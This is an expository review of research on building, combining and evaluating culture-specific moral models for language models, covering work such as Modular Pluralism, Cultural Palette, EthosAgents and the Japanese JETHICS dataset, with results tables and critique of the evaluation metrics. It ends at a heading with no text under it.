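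Asking a model directly gives better results. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 to estimate the average answers of people in 32 countries to 36 questions about family life and gender roles. The estimates' correlations with the real averages were 0.50 for Llama and 0.60 for GPT-4.1. Llama had scored close to zero in the test based on word probabilities. The two tests used different surveys, but the contrast suggests that the older method misses information that direct questions reveal.

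Neither model could have memorised these results, because the survey data came out in August 2025, after their training ended. Both models could still have learned from earlier rounds of the same survey.

The results by country don't fit a simple division between the West and the rest of the world. GPT-4.1's estimates were closest for the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, but Denmark and France were among its five worst, along with Taiwan, Greece and Japan. Llama did best on India and South Africa. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found that no model did well in every country covered by the Pew survey. The clear Western advantage in the study of 48 countries may therefore depend partly on the study's subject, because questions about purity and authority may draw out stereotypes that questions about working mothers do not.

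Results also depend on whether the model predicts a country's average or individual people's answers. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama the sex, age, education, religion and other details of 16,000 survey participants, 500 from each country, and had it predict each person's answers. The correlation with the real answers was only 0.28. India and South Africa, where Llama had estimated the averages best, were among the five countries with the largest errors in predicting individuals. This may be partly because individuals are harder to predict where people disagree more, even if the model has the country's average right.

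To capture such disagreement, researchers often ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the answers as a sample of the population. Dillion and colleagues tested this method on 144 moral scenarios rated by 727 Americans, and it was one of the worst they tried. Asking the model for the average and standard deviation, or for the share of people who would choose each answer, usually worked better. A developer could use these methods to build culture models that return a spread of opinion instead of one verdict, though smaller models had trouble giving usable shares.

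The models were poor at estimating their own errors, so a developer who wants to lower a culture model's weight on questions where it is unreliable can't use the model's own confidence estimates to find them.

### Ways to build a culture model

Training on survey answers requires little data. CultureLLM, which Cheng Li and colleagues presented in 2024, started from only 50 questions in the World Values Survey. The team had a language model reword the questions to produce more training examples, and trained separate models for nine cultures, which they defined mostly by language. On 60 datasets, the culture models beat GPT-3.5 by about 8 per cent on average. Many of these datasets test whether a model can recognise hate speech or offensive language. Recognising it requires some cultural knowledge, but a model can learn what offends people without learning what they think is right.

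Another method is to generate training conversations. In Li and colleagues' later CulturePark project, language models played people from different cultures and discussed cultural questions. These dialogues produced about 41,000 examples, which were used to train eight culture models. This method is cheap and can cover topics that no survey includes, but the training data is only as good as the role-playing. If the underlying model underestimates Moroccans' concern with purity, its simulated Moroccans probably will too, and a culture model trained on their conversations will learn the same error.

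In principle, training on text written within the culture avoids that problem. Newspapers, novels and forum posts contain moral judgements that people made for their own purposes, in their own words. But they also contain far more than morality, and their writers are not a representative sample. A model trained on such text certainly learns the language, but the evidence so far on whether it also learns the morality is mostly discouraging.

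### Learning a language without learning a morality

If models learned a culture's morality from its language, multilingual models would predict moral differences between countries better than English-only ones do. Mohammadi and colleagues compared small models of both kinds. BLOOM, trained on 46 natural languages, did almost exactly as well as the English-only GPT-2 Large at identifying the topics on which countries differ most. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.62 on the Pew data, and −0.12 for both on the World Values Survey. None of these figures is statistically significant, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. Ramezani and Xu describe an earlier study in which Arora and colleagues tested multilingual models in 13 languages and found no correlation between the models' answers and the values of the countries where people speak those languages.

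Larger models give different answers in different languages, but the differences don't match those between populations. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's answers in several languages with survey data. On personal and bioethical questions, its answers clustered around values typical of Western countries. Its answers on offences against civic rules were strict and varied little between countries, while those on political violence varied more. Overall, its answers matched the survey data best for Western countries.

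Zewail and her co-authors collected new answers to the questionnaire from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. They then questioned the models in those languages and got a similar result. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

Building the model in the country concerned may not solve the problem either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese and American models with people from both countries and found that American values persist in the Chinese models. Chinese developers have access to enormous amounts of Chinese text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Developers in many countries train on similar English web pages and sometimes on the output of American models, either of which could carry American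 values into a Chinese model.

### Learning from what people do

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, used inverse reinforcement learning on recorded behaviour instead of questionnaires or text. This technique looks for a reward function (a formula that scores each situation) that would make the behaviour sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score.

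In one experiment, 300 people living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a video game about cooking onion soup. Each player controlled one chef, and a computer controlled another whose onions were much further from the stove. Players could help the other chef by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time and therefore lowered their score. In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14.

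The team then trained one agent on each group's moves in that round. For each learned reward function, they calculated a sharing ratio, the average reward for giving an onion away divided by the average reward for cooking with it. The ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino players, and it stayed higher without further training in six new kitchen layouts that changed how much effort it took to help.

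A peer-reviewed version, *Culturally-attuned AI*, appeared in *PLOS ONE* in 2025. The experiment shows that the method can turn a difference in average behaviour into a difference in what agents value, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents learned two cultures. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how much people shared. The difference between the two ethnic groups was statistically significant only in the first round. The difference between men and women was about twice as large, so training one agent on men and another on women might have produced a sharper contrast.

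The test with new layouts also didn't compare the agents with people playing in those kitchens. The team only checked whether the Latino-trained agent shared more, as they expected. They also chose by hand the game features that the reward function could use, such as whether an onion was on the counter. For real moral situations, somebody would have to do the same or find a way for the system to learn the relevant features.

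Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to morality. The method treats what people do as evidence of what they value, so it can't distinguish a player who ignored the request for help from one who never noticed it. People also often fall short of their own standards. A model trained on tax returns might infer that a society approves of some cheating, even if most of its members, including some who cheat, would call it wrong.

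### When the test resembles the training

Ramezani and Xu trained and tested their models on the same surveys. They kept the test answers out of the training data, but the test questions had the same form and came from the same period as the training questions, and in two of the three tests they also covered the same topics. Success in such a test shows that a model can fill gaps in survey results, which could help estimate opinion in a country that a survey missed. This differs from the task of a moral model, whose users will describe particular situations and expect a judgement.

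Yao and colleagues found that general attitudes predict concrete judgements poorly, so a model could reproduce every survey average for a country and still misjudge the cases its people face. A more relevant test would use concrete judgements written and labelled by local people, such as those in JETHICS, a Japanese counterpart to the ETHICS dataset.

A test also needs a realistic upper limit on accuracy, because a second survey of the same people would not give identical results. Dillion and colleagues estimated this limit for their American scenarios by repeatedly splitting the participants in half. The two halves' average ratings differed by 0.23 points on a nine-point scale. No model can be expected to do much better than that, and one that came close would be about as accurate as a fresh sample of half the size. For most countries, no comparable figure exists for judgements of concrete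 cases.

The simplest check would be to test whether a model of Egypt predicts Egyptians' judgements better than a model of Denmark does. If it doesn't, training separate models has achieved nothing. Correlations are a poor tool for this check. In the invented example with theft, divorce and drinking, a perfect model of country A would have a correlation of 0.99 with opinion in country B, because people in both countries rank the three practices in the same order. But only people in A consider divorce and drinking acceptable on balance, so the model would be wrong about B's verdict on two of the three practices.

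## Experiments that combine several culture or value models

Researchers use "combining" to mean at least three different things. For a question such as whether adult children must support their elderly parents, a system can give a single answer for everyone whose culture has a model in the system, as MEC does. It can instead give an answer that suits one chosen culture, such as Kenya's, and use models of other cultures only to help find that answer. Or it can report how opinion divides, as a list of views or as percentages.

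A survey of Kenyans can show whether an answer fits Kenya, and an international survey can show whether a spread of answers is accurate, but no survey contains the correct joint verdict.

### Modular Pluralism

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) presented a system that much later work builds on or competes with. The system connects a large general model to a pool of small models, each trained on text from one community. When a user asks something, the community models write comments, and the large model uses them in one of three modes, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism.

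- In Overton mode, the large model reads all the comments and summarises them in one reply.
- In steerable mode, the user names a value or a social group. The large model picks the comment that reflects it best and bases its reply on that comment.
- In distributional mode, the large model answers the question once after each comment, and the system adds up the resulting probabilities.

For distributional mode, let *d*ᵢ be the probabilities that the large model gives to the possible answers after reading community *i*'s comment, and let *w*ᵢ be that community's share of the population. The combined distribution is

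*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 after reading three comments, and the three communities make up 30, 40 and 30 per cent of the population. The combined probability of "yes" is then 0.57.

This resembles the last step of MEC, but the numbers are already probabilities, so they need no normalising, and the output is a distribution instead of a single winning option. The large model produces these probabilities by judging what each community model's comment implies, so its own views can influence every term in the sum. Feng and colleagues measured a similar influence in Overton mode. On average, only about 51 per cent of the comments were reflected in the final reply, and about 34 per cent of the reply's sentences contained material that no community model had supplied.

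The six default community models represent political camps, not cultures. The team trained copies of Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news media and from social media, mainly Reddit. Most of this text came from the United States and other Western countries.

### Moral scenarios and world opinion

In distributional mode, the team compared the system's output with a target by means of the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with the average M, this is

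√[½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)], where KL(P‖M) = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*m*₁) + … + *p*ₙ log(*p*ₙ/*m*ₙ)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when they have no answers in common.

One test used MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios with two possible actions each. The target was complete certainty when one action is clearly better and an even split when the scenario is ambiguous. Chatbots tend to be confident in both cases. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, for example, had a distance from the target of 0.012 on the clear scenarios but 0.393 on the ambiguous ones. With the community models, the distance rose to 0.024 on the clear scenarios and fell to 0.329 on the ambiguous ones, and the overall distance fell from 0.201 to 0.170.

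Averaging tends to have this effect because the average of several conflicting distributions is less extreme than the most extreme of them. A simple instruction to reflect diverse values reduced the same model's overall distance almost as much, to 0.176. Across the models tested, Modular Pluralism's distance was on average 16.1 per cent lower than the strongest alternative's. The even split is also an assumption about how a model should respond to ambiguity rather than a measurement of how people divide.

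In the test on world opinion, Feng and colleagues told the model in the prompt which country it came from, then compared its probabilities with that country's real survey answers. For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), adding the community models reduced the average distance from 0.435 to 0.316. If people were evenly split between two options, a model that gave one of them 94 per cent would have the larger distance, and a model that gave it 84 per cent would have the smaller. The version that the team treated as ChatGPT before its training on human preferences did better both with the community models (0.274) and without them (0.360).

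The average gain was largest for the United States, at 25.8 per cent, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3 per cent. For the untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the system worsened the match with Nigeria, increasing the distance from 0.274 to 0.296.

By default, the team weighted all the community models equally rather than by population share. The estimates for Japan, Argentina and Nigeria therefore used the same six political models with equal weights, and only the country named in the prompt changed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether population-based weights would work.

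### Replacing political camps with continents

Feng and colleagues also trained a community model for each continent on CultureBank, a collection of descriptions of cultural norms. The table shows how ChatGPT did with three pools. Value coverage is the share of the values at stake in a situation that a classifier finds in the model's reply. A dataset lists the values for each situation, such as free speech when someone proposes taking down a website.

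| Community models | Distance on moral scenarios | Distance on world opinion | Value coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.153 | 0.316 | 29.0 |
| Continental | 0.140 | 0.322 | 25.8 |
| Both | 0.136 | 0.300 | 37.8 |

Models of continents did slightly worse than American political models at predicting world opinion, though one might expect them to do much better. The mixed pool did best on all three measures, perhaps partly because it gave ChatGPT more comments to work with. On a survey of US opinion, adding the continental models made the results worse.

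A further test better supports the idea of separate models. The team added a single Asian or African model to the political pool. The Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2 per cent on average, and the African one reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 per cent, while the results for unrelated countries remained about as good. A developer could therefore add a missing community without retraining the rest of the system. Feng and colleagues point out that this would also let a hateful group add its own model.

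### Cultural Palette

Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024) came closer to using one model per culture in *Cultural Palette*. They trained five models, one each for Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and used them to predict survey answers in individual countries.

The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to generate the training data from 7,805 questions that people from 75 countries had asked chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question from the perspective of each of five continents, criticised its answers, and revised them up to three times. The team instructed it to remove elements that belonged to other continents. They then trained each model to prefer its own continent's answers to those of the other four.

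This procedure probably exaggerates cultural differences. The answers form five distinct clusters, which Yuan and colleagues count as a strength, but in surveys, answers from different countries overlap widely on most moral questions. As with CulturePark's generated conversations, the models will also learn any stereotypes in the generated answers.

When a user asks about a country, the system combines the models in two ways. It first builds a "meta agent", a sixth model, by merging parameters from the other five. It compares the prompt with a description of each continent, which gives five similarity scores *s*₁ to *s*₅, and turns these into weights that add up to 1:

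*g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₅)]

If θᵢ stands for the parameters in which continent *i*'s model differs from the others, the meta agent's parameters are

θ = *g*₁θ₁ + … + *g*₅θ₅

plus the parameters that all the models share. A question about Thailand should therefore produce a meta agent that is mostly Asian. The weights depend on the wording of the prompt and have nothing to do with population or fairness. The system then has each continental model draft an answer, and the meta agent reinterprets the drafts from the target country's point of view and makes the final choice.

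In one of the paper's examples, the system has to say whether New Zealanders consider freedom or equality more important. The African and Asian models choose equality, the American and Oceanian models choose freedom, and the European model chooses "don't know". The meta agent chooses freedom, as did about 67 per cent of New Zealanders in the survey. Four of the five drafts discuss New Zealand itself, so the models are predicting a foreign country's views more than representing their own cultures, and the final answer is not a compromise between continents.

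The team tested the system on 18 countries. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The 2024 tests of Modular Pluralism used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Every system in the table except GPT-4o uses Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

| System | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 63.76 |
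| Instruction to reflect diverse values | 66.43 |
| One model trained on all five continents' data | 67.37 |
| GPT-4o | 71.88 |
| Modular Pluralism | 73.82 |
| Cultural Palette | 75.90 |
| Cultural Palette without the merged parameters | 70.60 |
| Cultural Palette without the drafts | 71.85 |

Cultural Palette beat Modular Pluralism in 15 of the 18 countries, with the largest gain in Nigeria, and fell slightly behind in Brazil, the Netherlands and Australia. Removing either the merging or the drafts lowered its score below that of Modular Pluralism.

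The gap between 67.37 and 71.85 is some evidence that training separate models and then merging them works better than training one model on everything. The team repeated the tests with Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, and Cultural Palette again scored highest, with 73.64 against 69.51 for Modular Pluralism. But the results for the jointly trained Qwen model match those for the merely instructed Llama model to the second decimal place in all 18 countries. This must be a copying error, so only the Llama results can be used for the comparison with joint training.

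### How similar scores can hide different answers

The two systems' scores are only about two points apart, but Cultural Palette's correlation with the survey answers was 0.555, while Modular Pluralism's was −0.044. This means that Modular Pluralism's probabilities were on average no higher for popular answers than for unpopular ones.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of a country's people answer yes to a question and 40 per cent answer no.

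| Predicted share answering yes (%) | Score (%) | Picks the majority's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.3 | Undecided |
| 40 | 97.1 | No |
| 80 | 96.5 | Yes |

A prediction of 40 per cent scores higher than one of 80 per cent, even though only the second identifies the majority answer. An even split scores higher than both and requires no knowledge of the country. The score mainly penalises overconfidence, so a system can do well by hedging on every question. The correlation is higher when a system gives more probability to the answers that more people chose.

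Yuan and colleagues attribute Modular Pluralism's low correlation to its learning from data on individual countries, which is scarce. This explanation doesn't fit the original system, whose community models learned from political text or from descriptions of whole continents. A simpler explanation is that averaging the large model's answers to six comments flattens the result, which improves the score without adding information about the country.

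Hedging might also explain why Cultural Palette scored higher than GPT-4o, which generated Cultural Palette's training data. Chatbots tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, which lowers their score even when that answer is the most popular one. So the higher score doesn't show that the five small models contain more information about these countries than GPT-4o does.

### Combining moral values instead of cultures

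In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues at IBM (2024) combined five agents, each trained to give answers that express one moral value: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity (similar to purity). For each value, a classifier trained on Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's data, rated the agent's answers during training. The share of answers that followed the intended value rose from 74 to 98 per cent for loyalty and from 75 to 97 per cent for care, though the team measured this with the same classifiers it had used to train the agents.

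Each user has a moral profile, a list of numbers *c*₁ to *c*₅ for how strongly that person holds each value. If *r*ᵢ is the rating of an answer on value *i*, the ideal answer has the highest value of

*c*₁*r*₁ + … + *c*₅*r*₅

This is a weighted sum like MEC's, but the weights describe one person, so the answer is fitted to that person. An aggregator model reads the question, the profile and the five agents' answers, then writes a reply without calculating the sum. The team trained the aggregator to reproduce human-written answers from the Moral Integrity Corpus.

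The aggregator's replies shared more words with the reference answers than any other system's did. But it had far more opportunity to learn the style of those answers, because it was trained on 91,000 examples from the same collection, while the Llama models it was compared with had at most a few examples in their prompts. Access to several moral viewpoints was evidently not enough to do well, since Llama 2 produced the worst result of all when the team gave it the five agents' answers and asked it to combine them.

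*Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026) addresses this problem by combining single claims instead of whole answers. A small language model splits the agents' answers into short moral claims, and the system forms every possible pair. A classifier rates each pair on the five values, which produces five lists of scores. The system then merges these lists in every combination of two or more. There are 26 such combinations and four ways to merge each, which gives 104 new lists. The system keeps five that differ strongly from the rest and repeats the process up to six times. Finally, the language model turns the top-ranked pair of claims into a reply.

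The table gives each method's average similarity in meaning to the reference answers, on a scale called BERTScore.

| Method | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Merging whole answers directly | 0.8621 |
| Best single agent | 0.8663 |
| Debate among the five agents | 0.8698 |
| Later version of IBM's aggregator | 0.8754 |
| A random pair of claims | 0.8827 |
| Fusion, one round | 0.9007 |
| Fusion, several rounds | 0.9098 |

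Picking two claims at random already beat IBM's aggregator. Wu and colleagues note that the reference answers are usually short, so a good part of the improvement may come from limiting the reply to two claims. The ranking method accounts for the rest of the gain, from 0.8827 to 0.9098.

The method would need changes before it could combine cultures, because its measure of the difference between two lists ignores which option received which score. It sorts each list from highest to lowest score, then compares the lists position by position. Suppose one culture's model scores three options at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another's scores the same options at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The sorted lists are identical, so the measured difference is zero, even though the two cultures rank the options in opposite orders. The system uses this measure to determine which lists to keep, how heavily to weight them in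 some of the merging methods, and when to stop.

### Debate between models

Models can also exchange arguments before they answer. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki and colleagues (2025) had two models discuss a cultural scenario and reach a final decision. They tested one version in which the models only debated and another in which each model could choose at every step between debating and reconsidering its own answer.

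They tested seven models on NormAd-ETI, which tests judgements of whether behaviour is socially acceptable in a particular country. Debate alone improved accuracy in 20 of 21 settings, while the version with self-reflection improved it in 14. Debate brought models of seven to nine billion parameters close to the 79.2 per cent accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the benefits were more even across cultural groups.

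The debaters were general models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Cohere's Aya 23, and neither side represented a culture. Ki and colleagues suggest that later work give the models specific roles. In the paper's scenarios, the country's own norms determine the answer, so the models only have to identify those norms. Two models defending different cultures would have no such fact to agree on, and the more persuasive one might win.

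### Tests in health care

Medical decisions often involve moral disagreement, for example over vaccination or the end of life. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests all three modes of pluralism with 13,601 health-related situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions from existing moral datasets and surveys. *VISPA* (2026) presents a method for selecting and activating values automatically, and uses both VITAL and the datasets from Modular Pluralism.

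Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, compared Modular Pluralism with simpler methods and with their own system, EthosAgents, which doesn't require training any community models. For each situation, a language model generates six characters, each with a core value, an ethical theory, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who reasons as a utilitarian. A second model writes a comment in each character's voice, and the main model combines the comments as in Modular Pluralism.

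The table shows the percentage of relevant values that each method's replies covered.

| Main model | No added comments | One community model | Six community models (Modular Pluralism) | Six characters (EthosAgents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 20.8 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 19.4 | 20.2 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 18.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 38.6 | 26.0 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
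| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 32.4 | 28.1 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 31.3 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.8 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

Modular Pluralism, which consults six community models, covered fewer values than the unassisted main model in six of seven cases. In all seven, it also covered fewer than the method that consults only the most suitable community model, although the difference was sometimes tiny. This is probably because the community models were trained on political news and Reddit and produced only vague comments about medicine, which the main model summarised instead of using its own knowledge. For example, in the case of someone who refuses a COVID-19 vaccine for political reasons, Modular Pluralism produced a general defence of individual choice.

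EthosAgents did best for five of the main models, but for Gemma and ChatGPT it covered fewer values than the model alone. For every main model, it came closer than the other methods to the distribution of human answers. The number of viewpoints explains only part of its success. With Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), one character raised coverage from 32.4 to 38.0 per cent, three raised it to 43.7, and six raised it only slightly further, to 44.3.

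Zhong and colleagues also reran Modular Pluralism on its original test of value coverage. With Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), they found coverage of 22.2 per cent, while Feng and colleagues had reported 29.4 per cent on practically the same set of situations. Small differences in set-up may explain this 7.2-point gap, but it is almost as large as the 7.8-point gap between the rerun and EthosAgents, which scored 30.0 per cent.

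In EthosAgents, a language model invents characters, all in English, that represent ethical theories and roles. These characters can remind a doctor of considerations that a single reply would leave out. They are not evidence of what patients in any particular culture believe, and in earlier experiments, models asked to speak for non-Western populations often misjudged them.

### Whether each model represents its community

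In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) objects that Modular Pluralism makes a "strong and difficult-to-test assumption" that each community model represents its population well. The weighted sum can be accurate even when the community models are not. Suppose two communities are the same size, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other support a policy. If both community models lead to an estimate of 50 per cent, the total is correct, but the system has misrepresented both communities and hidden their disagreement.

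Jo's objection applies at least as strongly to Cultural Palette. Yuan and colleagues tested their continental models separately, but the reference answers came from the dataset that GPT-4o had written, so the results show that the African model had learned GPT-4o's portrayal of Africa. The tests of African and Asian community models are better evidence because they used real survey answers. Adding one of these models improved predictions for countries on its continent, but the gains were small.

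Jo instead trained one model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, directly on the percentages of people who chose each answer in a US opinion survey. On questions the model had not seen in training, the average error fell from about 0.22 to 0.13. Error here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted answers would have to shift along the scale to match the real ones. Making the original model less confident on every question reduced the error to 0.17, so lower confidence explains most but not all of the improvement.

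A developer who only wants to report a spread of views can use this method instead of separate community models wherever good survey data exists. But how well the training carried over to new topics depended on how closely they were related to the old ones, and a model that Jo trained on answers from a television quiz lost some of its ability to write creatively. A single trained distribution also doesn't show which community holds which view.

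### Joint verdicts

None of these experiments tests a joint verdict across cultures. Cultural Palette and the debating models fit their answers to one country, and IBM's aggregator fits its answer to one user. Modular Pluralism and EthosAgents can fit an answer to a requested value or report a spread of answers. There is thus moderately encouraging experimental evidence for two meanings of "combining", fitting an answer to a particular country, user or value and reporting a spread of answers.

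Some experiments without culture models do produce joint verdicts. In 2023, Takeshita and colleagues combined models of three ethical theories using the ETHICS dataset. Wu and colleagues applied their fusion method to the commonsense section of the same dataset and reached 92.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.7 per cent for the best single classifier. Their five classifiers had all learned from the same labels and differed only in technique, so combining them cancelled out some of their errors but did not have to resolve any moral disagreement.

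Feng and colleagues came closest to a joint verdict across cultures when they tested the continental models on MoralChoice, where each scenario offers two actions. The system adds up the models' probabilities for each action with equal weights, so the action with the higher total could be taken as the verdict, but the team scored the probabilities instead. In the clear scenarios, the continents presumably agree, so almost any rule for combining the models would pick the same action. The choice of rule could matter in the ambiguous scenarios, but the target there was an even split, so the system scored best when it favored neither action.

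## How a combined moral model could be evaluated

Researchers test a model by comparing its answers with answers they have reason to trust. Takeshita and colleagues warned in 2023 that culture models would be hard to evaluate because researchers lack such answers.

### Why diversity might cost evaluability

The argument has five steps:

1. An ethical theory implies an answer to every moral question that is correct by the theory's own standard.
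2. Researchers can therefore check a theory model, at least in principle, by comparing its answers with those the theory implies.
3. Commonsense morality implies no single answer where ordinary people disagree, as they do about moral dilemmas and political issues.
4. A culture model reproduces the commonsense morality of its culture.
5. So a developer who replaces theory models with culture models gains diversity but loses the means to check the models on disputed questions.

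A moral theory can imply an answer that nobody can work out. For a utilitarian, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but finding it requires predicting the future and comparing different people's happiness. Two convinced utilitarians can disagree about both. In the 2023 paper's checks, the utilitarian model chose the labelled answer on 81.6 per cent of the utilitarian test items in ETHICS and 73.6 per cent of a harder set. The three philosophy students, who saw the same model's output for other sentences, judged that it fitted utilitarianism in all 12 cases. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the items differed, but neither crowdworkers' labels nor three students' opinions are an authoritative guide to what utilitarianism requires.

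In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers test moral reasoning in AI. They found no agreed list of what any ethical theory demands, so each team writes its own version of consequentialism or deontology. A model can do well on one team's version of consequentialism and badly on another's, and nobody can tell which result to believe.

Culture models, for their part, have an answer key of a different kind. "Is euthanasia wrong?" may have no agreed answer in Japan, but "What share of Japanese adults consider euthanasia wrong?" has one, and a good survey can estimate it. Kierans and colleagues separate the two tasks formally. In what they call the value problem, a model has to predict

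*P*(*j* | *q*, π)

which is the probability that a member of population π gives judgement *j* on question *q*. In the norm problem, the model has to produce a judgement together with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of a theory *T*. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. It might predict exactly how many people condemn a lie without being able to argue for any view of lying, or argue flawlessly from Kant's principles to a conclusion that most of the population rejects.

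The 2023 argument does not distinguish between checking whether a model accurately describes a theory or culture and checking whether that theory or culture is itself correct. When cultures replace theories, one can still check a model's accuracy, but there is no longer any standard by which the culture could be mistaken.

### JETHICS

Takeshita and Rzepka, who wrote the 2023 paper with a third researcher, later built a test of this kind for Japan. For *JETHICS* (2025), they collected 77,896 short examples in Japanese, following the design of the English ETHICS dataset. Japanese crowdworkers wrote and labelled the examples. Three or four other workers then checked each label, the majority decided whether it suited the example, and the team discarded examples on which the checkers split.

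About a quarter of the examples concern commonsense morality. One describes throwing a stone into a donation box and is labeled unacceptable. Each utilitarian example describes two similar situations, and the task is to choose the one that is happier for the person in it. In one pair, dry air makes a futon dry faster in one situation and makes someone thirsty in the other.

Takeshita and Rzepka measured how far the checkers agreed with a statistic called kappa:

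κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of judgements on which two checkers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows kappa for each category, along with the scores of GPT-4o and LLM-jp 13B, the best Japanese model the team tested.

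| Category | Kappa | GPT-4o (%) | LLM-jp 13B (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 0.74 | 94.3 | 89.0 | 50.0 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.18 | 93.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| Deontology: duties of a role | 0.78 | 87.6 | 69.2 | 6.3 |
| Deontology: refusing a request | 0.61 | 53.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Justice: impartiality | 0.78 | 53.2 | 34.0 | 6.3 |
| Justice: desert | 0.61 | 72.8 | 46.8 | 6.3 |
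| Virtue ethics | 0.59 | 44.5 | 36.0 | 3.1 |
| Average | 0.61 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 18.3 |

The checkers agreed far more about commonsense morality than about utilitarianism, contrary to what one would expect from the 2023 argument, on which theories should produce agreement and commonsense morality should produce disputes. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, the kappa of 0.74 for commonsense morality means that two checkers agreed 87 per cent of the time, and the kappa of 0.18 for utilitarianism means 59 per cent. The gap in raw agreement could be smaller if chance agreement was higher. For example, if the checkers approved 90 per cent of all labels, chance agreement would be 82 per cent, and the same kappas would mean agreement of about 95 and 85 per cent.

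Takeshita and Rzepka explain the low figure by pointing out that the checkers relied on their own ideas of well-being, which are highly subjective. This is plausible, and it undermines the claim that a theory fixes the answers. Utilitarianism yields an answer only after someone has settled what makes a life go well, and the checkers disagreed about that. (They did not have to judge whether any act was right by utilitarian standards, so the result concerns an ingredient of the theory more than the theory itself.)

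The high figure for commonsense morality is less impressive than it looks because writers were instructed to pair each wrong scenario with a clearly acceptable one and to avoid divisive subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and euthanasia. The 2023 argument was about those subjects. Takeshita and colleagues had not denied that researchers could test a model of Japanese morality on uncontroversial questions, which is what JETHICS shows.

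Discarding the disputed examples has a similar effect. It removes many unreliable labels, which Takeshita and Rzepka say protects the quality of the dataset, but it also removes the evidence of disagreement. With so few checkers, it also misses some disputed examples. If the population is evenly divided on a question, three randomly chosen checkers will still agree unanimously a quarter of the time, and the example will enter the dataset as if the question were settled. If the population divides 70 to 30, a majority of the three will side with the minority about 22 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 93.4 per cent on the utilitarian examples, where people barely agreed with one another, which makes sense if the surviving examples are mostly easy ones.

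In the deontology, justice and virtue categories, sentences come in groups that share an opening, and a model gets credit only if it judges every sentence in a group correctly. Virtue ethics groups seem to contain five sentences, since guessing succeeds about once in 32 attempts. A model that judged each of the five correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would score about 44 per cent, roughly the same as GPT-4o.

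GPT-4o's mistakes on commonsense items are also of more than one kind. It judged it acceptable to sing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a cartoon for small children, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, and to fry garlic for a daughter's lunch before her date, which suggests that it had missed some Japanese norms. But it also condemned "shopping without leaving any child in the car in midsummer", which looks like a misreading. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of failure. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters improved from 80.4 to 87.2 per cent after another developer trained it further on Japanese text, but the improvement could come from better knowledge of Japanese morality or just of the Japanese language.

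Takeshita and Rzepka are cautious about what a high score would mean. They cite Talat and colleagues' point that an action isn't right just because several people label it so. They add that even if the agreement of a whole society could make an action right, the labels come from only three or four people.

### Checking the parts and checking the whole

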